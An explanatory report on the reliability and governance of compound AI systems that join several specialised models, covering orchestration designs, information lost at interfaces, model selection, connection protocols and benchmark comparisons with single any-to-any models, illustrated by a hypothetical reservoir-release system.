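# Reliability and governance of AI systems built from several specialised models

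## What are these systems, and which decisions do they support?

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting components, at least one of them an AI model. A voice translator is a small example, though its users see a single product. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that uses three models: the first turns speech into text, the second translates the text, and the third turns the translation back into speech.

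Larger systems add models for images, video and forecasting, along with search tools and databases. Organisations that run power grids, reservoirs, hospitals and relief programmes have an obvious interest in these systems because they base decisions on camera feeds, phone calls, forecasts and written rules together. There is less evidence on how widely these organisations already use such systems than on how compound systems fail elsewhere.

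### Components and the joints between them

A component is a model, search tool, database or piece of ordinary software that forms one part of the system. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts components into three kinds. AI models predict, generate or classify. Algorithms follow fixed rules to dispatch requests, check the quality of outputs, combine results and enforce limits. Tools, such as a database or a search index, supply what the other two cannot compute. Control logic connects the components by determining which one processes an input, what background information it receives and how the partial results are combined.

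In many recent systems, a language model does much of the work of connecting the specialised models. The orchestrator splits a request into steps, assigns them and combines the results. It often has to work across modalities, which are kinds of data such as text, images, video or audio.

An interface is the agreed form in which one component passes its output to the next. It covers the file format, the units, the time a measurement refers to, and what the designers chose to leave out. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after ground software supplied thruster data in English units to trajectory models that needed metric ones.

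AI models often pass information to each other in ordinary language, which is flexible but loses detail. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that continue a children's picture book. In its orchestrated set-ups, a model that takes in images and text looked at the current page and wrote the next page's narration, a prompt for an image generator, and a description of the speech for a speech generator, with attributes such as emotion, speed and pitch. An image generator that accepts only a text prompt never receives the original picture, so any detail the first model leaves out of the prompt is lost. The researchers therefore also tried a generator that could take the current picture along with the prompt.

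The term "compound AI system" comes from a 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a laboratory at the University of California. Chen, Ye and Wang (2026), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace it to that post, which described a trend: the better results were increasingly coming from compound systems rather than from language models working alone. Their survey puts the idea as a formula,

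Compound AI System = f(L, C, D),

where L is the set of large language models, C the set of other components, each with its own function, output and parameters, and D the design that connects them. Retraining a language model without joining it to anything else does not count.

Other researchers define these systems differently. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) defines them by their use of several AI components instead of a single model, and focuses on systems that give many copies of the same language model different prompts and then merge the answers. The broad definition at the start of this section suits public services better, because a system in which a river forecasting model feeds a scheduling program can fail where the two connect, even if it contains no language model.

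The difference between a model and a system also matters because EU law gives separate duties to the suppliers of each. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37 for their definitions, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that the definitions were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the boundary between model and system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. (They use "interface" for the connection to the user or the environment; this report uses it for the joint between two components.) Under these definitions, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model and the database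 the model searches are both part of the system, so a developer can change how the system behaves without changing any model.

### One model, or several owners

An any-to-any model is a single model that takes in and produces several modalities itself. In *MODUS*, Ye, An and colleagues (2026) built one that handles 15, including text, colour images, outlines of objects and depth maps, which record how far each point in a scene is from the camera. They argue for a single network because a system with a language model in the middle has to turn a depth map into a written description before it can produce a picture, and the description loses fine spatial detail. MODUS can convert one directly to the other. It has two sets of parameters, one for sequences such as text and one for images, but both work from the same running context and need no written message between them.

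Product labels are a poor guide to the kind of system behind them. Hyeon and colleagues needed a middle category, "semi-orchestration", for models that produce two of the three modalities in their test and borrow an outside model for the third. Of the four any-to-any models they tried, only one produced text, image and speech in a single pass, and they had to call the other three once for each modality. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a model meant to create anything from any input, but its first release produced only video, with image and audio output to follow. Once an engineer connects an any-to-any model to a database of river levels, the model becomes one component of a compound system.

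Compound systems also differ from groups of agents that belong to different parties. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it repeat a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, excludes anything without that loop. The voice translator doesn't have one, so it is a compound system without agents. Other compound systems contain several agents.

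Governance depends on who has authority over the agents. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) defines an agent's principal as the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and to whom it is accountable. All agents in a single-principal system answer to the same principal, while a multi-principal system has at least two independent principals, none of which can give orders to another's agents. The paper's example is two engineers whose coding agents edit the same login software. One agent fixes a bug in how access tokens expire while the other removes duplicated code from the same files. The changes may conflict openly, one set may silently overwrite the other, or they may merge into code that looks plausible but makes no sense. A manager can settle such a conflict within one organisation, but nobody can settle it between independent principals unless they agreed beforehand on how to do so.

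Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The systems in this report belong to the first tier, because a single utility or hospital configures the whole system, though it may buy the models from several suppliers. If neighbouring utilities each sent an agent to bargain over scarce power, their system would belong to the second tier, where the problems are harder.

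Even the first tier contains fewer systems than the literature might suggest. The same researchers consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that firms rarely connect agents on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. Where customer-facing systems did have several agents, one typically passed the query to a specialist, and often only one was active at a time. The sectors they list are online marketplaces, insurance, financial services and start-ups that sell agents, but not utilities or hospitals.

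### Advising on an allocation and carrying it out

Critical societal resources here means electricity, water, hospital capacity, emergency aid and public benefits. A grid operator short of supply chooses which districts lose power first. A hospital decides which patients get its last intensive-care beds, a relief agency decides which areas to send trucks to first, and a benefits office decides which claims to pay and which to investigate. In each case an institution divides a limited supply, and most of the people affected cannot turn to another provider. Some decisions, such as those on benefits claims, can wait for a second opinion, but a grid fault may leave only seconds to respond.

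A system can be used for decision support, where a person or institution uses its output to decide, or for automated allocation, where the output takes effect by itself. Automated allocation can, for example, stop a payment or send a command to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines.

Systems that recommend and systems that decide both count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Its definition, which the EDPS guidance quotes, lists recommendations and decisions among the outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It follows a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many regulators have borrowed. The OECD's 2019 version named three elements of an AI system: sensors, a logic that maps inputs to outputs, and actuators that change something in the world.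 As Sun and colleagues point out, this left open how to treat a system whose output a person acts on. A program that computes a credit score has no actuator unless the bank employee who grants or refuses the loan counts as one, which the OECD's diagram allowed. On that reading, an engineer who opens a dam's gates on a computer's advice is also part of the system.

The practical difference is whether an agent needs approval before it acts. The protocol that Qian and colleagues designed for software agents allows two arrangements. In the first, an agent proposes a change, a coordinator reviews and authorises it, and the agent carries it out and reports back. In the second, the agent acts first and gives notice afterwards, and someone has to make a compensating change if a conflict is found. The second arrangement is tolerable for a file edit but not for sending water down a valley for an hour,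 because no later change can compensate for that.

Some cases fall in between, such as a recommendation that takes effect after ten minutes unless someone objects. A person formally has final authority, but the system is closer to acting than to advising.

### A hypothetical reservoir

In a hypothetical example, a water authority runs a reservoir above a town. A storm is coming, and the engineer on duty must decide how much water to release over the next several hours. If the authority releases too little now, the reservoir may fill and force a much larger release at the height of the storm. If it releases too much, it floods the town and wastes water it will want in summer.

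The authority has a compound AI system with six components.

| Component | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Video from cameras at the dam | Water level and position of each gate |
| Speech recogniser | Calls from crews in the field | Written transcripts |
| River forecaster | Rainfall and river-gauge readings | Expected inflow over the coming hours |
| Language model | The three outputs above and the authority's operating rules | A recommended release with reasons; instructions for the map and the warning |
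| Image generator | A description of the expected flooding | A flood map for the public |
| Speech generator | The text of the warning | A spoken public warning |

The language model is the orchestrator. The system has no connection to the gates. The engineer reads the recommendation, decides, and orders the gates moved. The map and the spoken warning go out only once the engineer approves them. The arrangement is therefore decision support with a single owner. It deliberately uses a questionable tool for the flood map, an image generator, which can draw a convincing map of a flood that will not happen. The normal tool would be a hydraulic model, which computes where water will flow.

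### Correct parts, wrong answer

Each of the six components has a specification, a written statement of what it must do and how well. The vision model must read the water level to within a few centimetres. The speech recogniser must keep its word errors below a limit. The forecaster's central estimate must be close to the true inflow on average, and its range must contain the true inflow most of the time. The language model must apply the operating rules correctly to the figures it receives. The last two components must respectively draw and speak what their instructions contain. The authority can test each component separately, and all six can pass.

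Safety engineers have long known that this is not enough. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson reserves the term "system accidents" for accidents that arise from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, also lost in 1999, was probably such a case. The most likely explanation is that sensors on its legs briefly gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew the sensors could give this false signal, but the software's written requirements, which the software met, did not mention it.

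*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", even when one organisation controls them all. The paper covers language-model agents, but the reservoir example shows that the problem can also arise in systems without agents.

Suppose that on the night of the storm the forecaster produces a central estimate of inflow and a range, the top of which would fill the reservoir. The interface to the language model has room for only one number, so it carries the central estimate. The language model applies the rules to that number and recommends a modest release, which the engineer accepts. The inflow then comes in near the top of the range, the reservoir fills, and the authority has to open the gates wide at the worst moment. The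 forecast and the language model's reasoning were both sound, but nobody had specified that the language model should receive the range.

The outputs can also contradict one another. After a late call from a crew, the language model revises its plan and the image generator redraws the map to show the river road under water. But the speech generator has already received the earlier text, so the recorded voice directs residents to leave by that road. An inspector at the water authority who compared the map with its instructions, and the recording with its text, would find both correct. Hyeon and colleagues designed their picture-book test to catch contradictions between outputs that are each plausible, by scoring the image, narration and speech separately and then together. Their evidence comes from 900 page turns in children's books, not from flood warnings.

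## How does an orchestrator coordinate several models?

The map and the spoken warning in the reservoir example contradicted each other because no component was responsible for keeping them consistent. That is the orchestrator's job, and to do it the orchestrator has to decide which steps a request needs, which component does each, what must finish first and what each component receives.

### Two early designs

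Researchers worked out the basic pattern in 2022 and 2023, with models that are now obsolete. In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) connected ready-made models by having them exchange text. One of their systems worked out what a person wearing a camera was doing. A vision model listed the places and objects in the picture. A language model suggested sounds one might hear there, and an audio model picked the most likely. The language model then proposed activities, the vision model ranked them against the picture, and the language model wrote a summary. None of the models needed further training. But the researchers had scripted the exchange in advance, using templates that the software filled in, so a new kind of task needed a new script.

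In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) had the language model write the script too. ChatGPT was the orchestrator, and the specialised models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The system handled a request in four stages.

In the first stage, planning, ChatGPT received the request, a list of the 24 kinds of task the system supported and a few worked examples, and wrote a task list in a fixed format. Each entry had four fields: the kind of task, an identifying number, the numbers of any tasks that had to finish first, and the inputs. If an input did not exist yet, the entry held a placeholder with the number of the task that would produce it. Suppose a user wanted a picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a figure in a photograph. Task 0 detected the pose. Task 1 generated the picture, and its inputs were listed as the words "a girl reading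 a book" and a placeholder for the result of task 0.

Next, in the model selection stage, the software kept only models of the right kind and ranked them by number of downloads. It gave ChatGPT descriptions of the top few, and ChatGPT picked one. The researchers accepted downloads, a measure of popularity, as a rough sign of quality. In the execution stage, the software ran each task after the tasks it depended on had finished, replaced the placeholders with real outputs, and ran unconnected tasks at the same time. Finally, ChatGPT composed an answer from the plan, the chosen models and their results.

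Three human experts judged how the system handled 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the orchestrator, 91% of the plans could run, 78% were a reasonable response to the request, and the final result satisfied 63% of the requests. A current model would do better on all three measures. They are still worth separating, because a plan can run without being reasonable, and a reasonable plan can still produce a bad result.

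HuggingGPT wrote its whole plan in one go. Other agent programs of the time, such as AutoGPT, chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Shen and colleagues found that planning step by step needs many more calls to the language model and can lead to an endless loop after one bad step, but that a plan written in one go may not be correct or the best available.

### The reservoir as a task list

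In the HuggingGPT style, the water authority's system would produce a list like this one.

| No. | Task and component | Waits for | Fields received | Fields handed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read level and gates (vision model) | – | Camera video | Level in metres, gate positions, time of the frame |
| 2 | Transcribe calls (speech recogniser) | – | Audio, crew's location | Transcript, time of the call |
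| 3 | Forecast inflow (river forecaster) | – | Rainfall and gauge readings | Central estimate and range in cubic metres per second, hours covered |
| 4 | Recommend a release (language model) | 1, 2, 3 | All of the above, operating rules | Release and reasons, roads likely to flood, warning text, plan version |
| 5 | Draw the map (image generator) | 4 | Roads likely to flood, plan version | Map, plan version |
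| 6 | Speak the warning (speech generator) | 4 | Warning text, plan version | Recording, plan version |

Tasks 1 to 3 can run at the same time, and so can tasks 5 and 6. Two of the fields would have prevented the failures described earlier. The first is the range that task 3 passes on with its central estimate, which lets the language model plan for the high end. The second is the plan version, which lets a simple program block publication when the map and the recording come from different plans.

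The "waits for" column also shows which tasks are out of date when a result changes after the first run. When a late call from a crew changes the output of task 2, tasks 4, 5 and 6 are out of date because they depend on it directly or indirectly. On the night of the storm, the system repeated tasks 4 and 5 but not task 6, which left the old recording in place.

### What text leaves out

In this design the language model receives only the text that other components write about the video and sound. Zeng and colleagues saw the drawback early on. Their system's captions often left out details such as shirt colour, facial expression or the relative positions of objects, because the vision model was better at naming categories than at describing scenes. On 100 test images, the captions scored 44.5 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. A system trained on captions from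 the same collection scored 152.4. Some of the gap reflected style, since Zeng and colleagues' system tended to write longer captions than those in the collection.

Later components cannot make up the loss. If X is the video, T the description and Y an answer that depends on the video only through the description, then information theory gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; T),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The answer can contain no more about the video than the description did. At the dam, the vision model reports the water level and the gate positions, as its specification requires. A tree trunk drifting towards a gate is plain in the video, but it has no field, so the language model cannot take it into account however well it reasons.

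An ordinary transcript of speech records the words but not the tone, pauses or background noise. A crew member who shouts "the gate is holding" over a roar of water produces the same transcript as one who says it calmly. A transcript also tends to give only one reading of an unclear word. If the recogniser rated "fifty" almost as likely as "fifteen" but wrote "fifteen", the text doesn't show that the word was uncertain.

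Designers can add fields for information they know they will need, such as a confidence score for each word, much as Hyeon and colleagues' picture-book system passed on emotion and pitch alongside the narration. They can also send the original image or audio with the text, if the language model accepts it. This takes more computing, but it helps when the model needs information that no field covers.

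### Who exchanges messages with whom

Groups of language-model agents face a similar loss, because each has to compress what it has found into messages, while a single agent keeps everything in one history. How much this matters depends partly on who sends messages to whom. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe a system of agents as

S = (A, E, C, Ω).

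A is the set of agents and E is the environment in which they act. C is the communication pattern, a list of which agents exchange messages. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether the orchestrator can overrule them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. Each agent repeatedly takes an action α = π(h) based on its history h, receives an observation o = E(α) from the environment, and adds both to its history.

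Kim and colleagues kept the tools, instructions and computing budgets the same and compared four patterns with a single agent.

| Pattern | Who exchanges messages | How the answer comes about | Coordination overhead, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent with an aggregator only | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator with each agent | The orchestrator assigns subtasks and reviews results, over several rounds | 285% |
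| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree | 263% |
| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some direct links between agents | The orchestrator keeps control while agents also consult one another | 515% |

In the independent pattern, the aggregator does not even take a vote, because the researchers wanted to see what working in parallel achieves by itself. They found that errors spread further in this pattern than in the centralised one, where the orchestrator can catch some of them.

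The centralised pattern also describes the reservoir system, although most of its components are not agents. The image generator and the speech generator exchange no messages, so only the orchestrator can detect a disagreement between the map and the recording. A hybrid design could send the list of flooded roads directly from one generator to the other, but every extra link is another interface to specify and test. Six components, including the orchestrator, need five links if everything goes through the orchestrator and fifteen if each is linked to every other.

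### A media pipeline from 2026

*Genflow Ad Studio* (Das, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that makes video advertisements, and covers its entire pipeline of specialised models in unusual detail.

The system starts from a company's website. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the site's code and fills in a typed schema, which is a list of required fields with the type of value each may hold. The fields include approved colours, fonts, tone of voice and visual clichés to avoid. An image model cleans up the company's product photographs. Gemini then takes the role of "Director" and writes a script scene by scene, again in a fixed format, with the camera angle, focal length, lighting and movement for each. (The Director does most of what an orchestrator does. The paper gives the name "Orchestrator" to a different agent, which only writes corrections.)

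Veo, a video generator, renders the scenes one at a time. Video models tend to change the look of a product or a person between calls, so the software gives Veo the last frame of each scene as the starting image for the next. It passes the image directly, with no written description in between. This sets how a scene begins, but the look can still change later in the scene.

Two models, each able to process both images and text, then check each scene in parallel. One compares the movement and camera work with the script, and the other looks for garbled lettering, distorted products and wrong colours. If either finds a fault, the Orchestrator turns the criticism into a new prompt and Veo renders the scene again, up to a set number of attempts.

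The researchers tested the system on 100 advertisements, half of them simple and half complex. A single pass without the pipeline produced an acceptable video in 42% of cases, and Genflow did so in 89%. About three quarters of the single-pass failures were complex advertisements. Genflow raised the pass rate for these from 12% to 80%, but they took 38.6 seconds on average instead of 9.4 and cost about 4 cents instead of 0.3. The remaining 11% of all advertisements never passed, mainly because one object hid part of another in a complicated way, as when a hand covers part of a brightly lit product. The checkers identified these faults correctly, but no rewording of the prompt got Veo to fix them.

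These pass rates need some caution because the judge was the same kind of model as the checker inside the loop. The researchers ran the judge separately and had three people rate 25 of the videos. The human scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84, which is reassuring, though 25 videos is a small sample.

Das and colleagues also report that 99.3% of the Director's plans were parseable, meaning that ordinary software could read them as valid data in the agreed format. In a larger run of 250 tests, the figure was 99.1%. This reliability is valuable because one missing bracket can stop the next program in a pipeline. But a parser checks only form. It can confirm that the focal length is a number and that every scene has a lighting entry, but it will also accept a script that advertises the wrong product.

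The reservoir list above is also parseable, but it contains a mistake. Tasks 5 and 6 wait for the language model's recommendation when they should wait for the engineer's decision. If the engineer orders a larger release than the system recommended, the map and the warning will understate the flood. Checking that every field is present and every dependency refers to a real task would not reveal the mistake, because finding it requires knowing what the map is for.

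### Choosing the models together

An orchestrator, or the engineer who sets it up, also has to decide which model performs each step. The obvious method is to test the candidates on each step separately and choose the one that does best. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, examined when this works.

Some systems have a fixed set of steps, each of which calls a language model. An allocation f assigns a model to every step, and P(f) is the share of tasks the whole system gets right with that allocation. The aim is to find the f with the highest P(f). With K models and L steps there are K^L allocations, so ten models and six steps give a million, which is too many to try.

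In their clearest example, the first step finds one entry in a long table and the second solves the sum in that entry, such as 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), where the comparison counts as 1 if it is true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the sums right but often picked the wrong entry. Using one model for both steps scored at most 30%, while using Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second scored 100%.

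Here the best model for each step did give the best system, but that combination was hard to find from the final score alone. The researchers tried a search that changed one model at a time and kept any change that raised the score, and it got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both steps. Putting Claude in the first step improved that step, but the second step still failed, so the score did not change. Their own method, LLMSelector, has another language model grade each step separately, which let it find the right pair after trying 10 of the 25 combinations. On four established test sets, LLMSelector beat the best single model by five to about ten percentage points. The paper also reports much larger gains, of 56 and 70 points, but these come from two artificial test sets.

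Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the best model for each step gives the best system if three conditions hold. First, improving one step must never make the whole system worse. Second, the ranking of models for a step must stay the same whichever models fill the other steps. Third, a model that does better at its own step must never make another step worse. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions on individual steps do not always hold in practice.

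One of their examples suggests why. In it, three models propose answers and three others debate them. When GPT-4o filled every position, all three proposers gave the same wrong answer, 8, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose. When three different models proposed answers, they gave 8, 3 and -18, and the debaters correctly chose 3. A model's usefulness in one position depended on which models filled the others.

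Improving one component can even make the whole system's output worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) reproduces a case from an image-captioning system. A detector lists the objects in a picture, and a language model turns the list into a sentence. The detector had wrongly listed a computer and was unsure about a pair of glasses, and the caption read "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When researchers corrected the list and marked every item as certain, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the list included no person. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which examined a captioning system of this kind, suggests that designers may tune a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, and that the tuning can backfire once somebody corrects those mistakes.

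Improving one model can make the models after it perform worse, even when those later models are retrained. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) report cases of this, including in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras.

The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Suppose the old river forecaster ran about 10% too high, and the authority told the language model to reduce its figures accordingly. The authority then buys a forecaster with no such bias. The new forecaster beats the old one in every test, but the language model still reduces the figures, so the system plans for about 10% too little water. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call such hidden dependencies undeclared couplings. Their examples include a prompt that assumes another model's output will have a certain format. Ordinary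 software has tools that record which versions of its parts work together, but no such tool tracks these couplings. The whole system therefore needs to be tested again whenever a model changes, including when the supplier makes the change.

### Protocols for connecting the parts

For years, developers wrote separate code to connect each pair of components, but shared protocols are now replacing much of it. Chen, Ye and Wang, in their survey of compound systems, group these standards into three layers: tool descriptions that a language model can read, protocols for calling the tools, and protocols for communication between agents. No single standard covers all three layers.

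Anthropic introduced the best-known protocol for calling tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Under MCP, a river forecaster could run on a server that publishes what inputs it needs and what outputs it returns, and any compatible orchestrator could call it. The current version, released on 28 July 2026, makes each request self-contained, so the server no longer has to keep a session open between calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If one step creates something that a later step needs, the tool can return an identifier, which the language model passes on with the next call. MCP's developers prefer this because the model can see the identifier and reason about it, but the model can also pass on the wrong one. The new version also standardises labels that let engineers trace a request through every server it reaches, which should make it easier to find where a fault began.

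A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents from different suppliers delegate work to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and a competing protocol from IBM merged into it that August. The first stable version, released in March 2026, included signed cards so that agents can verify one another's identity. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, and companies already use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones, though the announcement mentions no power or water utilities.

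A water authority that runs all its own components has little need for the A2A protocol, but it might use A2A to request a forecast from an agent at the national weather service. The protocol would cover how the two agents exchange the request and the forecast. It does not cover what an agent does internally, as an article from the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the reply would not show which model made the forecast or which river gauges it used unless the weather service chose to include that information.

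## Do several specialised models beat one model that handles everything?

An any-to-any model would remove much of this coordination. The water authority could give one model the camera footage, the calls and the operating rules, and get back a recommendation, a map and a recording, with no prompts passing between separate generators. The evidence on whether the results would be as good comes from picture books, illustrated stories and image editing, not from public services.

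### The picture-book test

The most detailed comparison is Omni-StoryBench, the picture-book test that Hyeon and colleagues published in September 2026. Each of its 900 items is one page turn. The system receives the current illustration and narration, some facts about the book, and written conditions for the next page, and must produce the next illustration and narration and a line of speech by one character. The conditions specify who appears, what they do and feel, where the scene takes place and what the speaker wants to get across. AI models wrote the conditions after looking at the real next page, and 16 people reviewed and corrected them.

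The researchers ran 32 configurations. Eighteen were orchestrated, of which twelve used a large model as the planner (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 or GLM-4.6V) and six used a model with only 4 billion parameters. Ten were partly joined, the middle category, which uses an outside model for one modality. The other four were any-to-any models.

A configuration's total is the plain average of seven scores, each on a ten-point scale:

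Total = (10B + 10C + 10M + J_text + J_image + J_speech + J_all) / 7.

B measures how close the narration is in meaning to the real next page, and C measures how similar the illustration is to the real one. M is the share of four voice attributes (emotion, speed, pitch and gender) that match the target. Each J is the average rating from three AI judges, with J_all covering the three outputs together. These averages exclude missing outputs, which the researchers report separately. They also recalculated the totals with every missing output or unusable rating scored as zero.

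| Design | Configurations | Mean total | Mean total with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated, large planner | 12 | 7.61 | 7.61 |
| Orchestrated, 4-billion-parameter planner | 6 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| Text-and-speech model with an outside image generator | 6 | 6.80 | 6.67 |
| Text-and-image model with an outside speech generator | 4 | 5.43 | 4.72 |
| Any-to-any | 4 | 5.79 | 5.61 |

Every configuration with a large planner beat all 20 of the others. The six configurations with small planners won 59 of their 84 pairwise comparisons with the 14 any-to-any and partly joined configurations. All six beat three of the four any-to-any models, but the fourth, Dynin-Omni, scored 6.94 and beat five of the six.

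Orchestrated systems also rarely left anything out. None lost more than six spoken lines in 900 page turns, and those with GPT-5.4 or Claude lost nothing. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, an any-to-any model from the Korean company Naver, produced no speech in 115 cases. It wrote no usable line to speak in 51 of them and returned no audio in the other 64. Omni-Diffusion left out speech 85 times, although *Omni-Diffusion* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reports better speech synthesis than existing specialised speech models.

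A system that joins several models can still produce incomplete output. MMaDA, a text-and-image model that had to plan for an outside speech generator, wrote unusable plans for 187 page turns, and all three outputs were missing each time, whereas the single model Dynin-Omni omitted no outputs.

### Weak pictures and the plan behind them

Hyeon and colleagues ranked each of the 32 configurations against the others in text, image and speech, and noted the modality in which it ranked lowest. This was image for 14 configurations, text for nine and speech for nine. The pictures usually suited the book in general, but details such as a character's appearance or the position of objects were often inconsistent from one page to the next.

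Switching the image generator from FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.1-Kontext raised the total in all ten pairs of otherwise identical configurations. With GPT-5.4 as the planner, for example, the judges' image rating rose from about 5.8 to 6.5. FLUX.1-dev works from a text prompt alone, while Kontext can also use the current illustration. The result fits the loss of detail in text prompts described earlier, but the two generators are different models, so the extra picture may not explain the entire gain.

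Image and speech scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.693 across the 32 configurations. Both also rose with text scores, so the researchers calculated how closely image and speech were related once text was held constant. The formula for this partial correlation is

r(IS·T) = (r_IS − r_IT × r_ST) / √((1 − r_IT²)(1 − r_ST²)),

where I, S and T stand for image, speech and text. The correlation of text with image was 0.824 and with speech 0.880. The formula then gives about −0.12 (−0.122 from the unrounded scores), which means that image and speech were almost unrelated among systems with equally good text. Text, by contrast, remained clearly related to both image (0.626) and speech (0.758).

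A likely explanation is that the planner writes both the narration and the instructions for the other two generators, so a good plan improves all the output, while a better voice does not improve the picture. The correlations cannot prove this, particularly because many configurations share a planner or a generator.

The test measures contradictions between outputs only indirectly. When the judges rate all three outputs together, they use four criteria: fit with the facts about the book, continuity with the current page, compliance with the written conditions, and agreement with the real next page. No criterion covers whether the picture, narration and voice agree with one another. If a flood map and a recorded warning contradicted each other, a judge using these criteria would mark the pair down because at least one departed from the plan. But the judge would also mark down a map and a recording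 that agreed with each other and were both wrong. A water authority would want to tell these faults apart, because it can find a contradiction by comparing the outputs but has to check them against the plan to find a shared error.

### Better parts or a better design?

The large gap at the top of the table does not show that orchestration is the better design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were frontier commercial models, while the any-to-any models were open research models. A stronger planner would probably have done better in almost any arrangement.

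The small planners are a fairer comparison. Even with Nitro-T, an image generator of only 1.2 billion parameters, they still outperformed the same three any-to-any models. This suggests that specialised generators help even when no part of the system is very large. The result is weaker evidence against any-to-any models in general, because Dynin-Omni did about as well as the small planners.

Dynin-Omni's ranking depends heavily on the scoring method. It rises from 15th place to first when only the three automatic measures are used, because its narrations and pictures were the closest to the real next page. The AI judges gave its narrations an average of 6.2, compared with more than 9 for those of the large planners. Those planners wrote 219 to 245 characters a page, about twice as much as the real books' 107, while Dynin-Omni wrote 143. The judges may have rewarded the extra detail, although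 adjusting for length, as Hyeon and colleagues did, did not change which system came first.

The automatic measures also call for caution. They score output by its similarity to the published page, and the storybooks are public, so any of the models may have trained on them. Dynin-Omni also comes from the Seoul laboratory that built the test, and the two papers share authors.

AI judges can share biases, so the researchers also asked 24 people to rate outputs. They gave an average of 7.8 to systems with large planners, 6.7 to those with small ones, 5.1 to partly joined systems and 4.6 to any-to-any models. The AI judges ranked the four groups in the same order. But the human ratings covered only ten page turns, too few to separate systems with similar scores.

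The task itself may favour orchestration. On average, 83% of the words in the analysed text fields came from descriptions and conditions added for the test, and the rest came from the book. A planner that reads instructions well therefore has most of what it needs in writing. In a real flood, no one provides a written description of the next scene, and a system that has to work out what is happening from video might lose more by turning the video into text.

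### Tests with more comparable models

Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences in strength between models in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They studied image edits that require some reasoning. For example, if a user asks to see a candle after an hour of burning, the system has to work out that the candle should be shorter. They trained three versions of one small model on the same editing examples. The first did the whole job, the second only wrote an explicit instruction for the edit, and the third carried out such an instruction, with access to the original picture and request. They then compared the first version with a pipeline of the other two.

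On this task, the single model did slightly better than a pipeline with equivalent components, scoring 18.9 against 16.7 on one set of edits and 68.3 against 66.5 on another. It did worse on edits that depended on logic, scoring 9.4 against the pipeline's 11.8. In practice, a pipeline's buyer can choose a stronger model for each step, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much that would matter.

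They also found that one model's abilities can interfere with each other. When the same parameters processed everything, training on both image understanding and image generation improved understanding but made generation worse. When all visual data went through a separate set of parameters, generation improved but understanding got worse. The researchers largely avoided this trade-off within a single model by giving image generation its own parameters and leaving understanding with the language model.

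A single model would seem to have the most to gain in keeping a long series of pictures consistent, since its earlier pictures can remain in its context. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Unified Multimodal Models to Long-Horizon Interleaved Generation*, using 100 illustrated stories and a large model from the Chinese company Tencent. GPT-6 rated how well visual details from earlier pictures persisted in later ones, on a five-point scale. The Tencent model scored 3.77, compared with 3.14 for the best of six image generators working from an outside planner's prompts.

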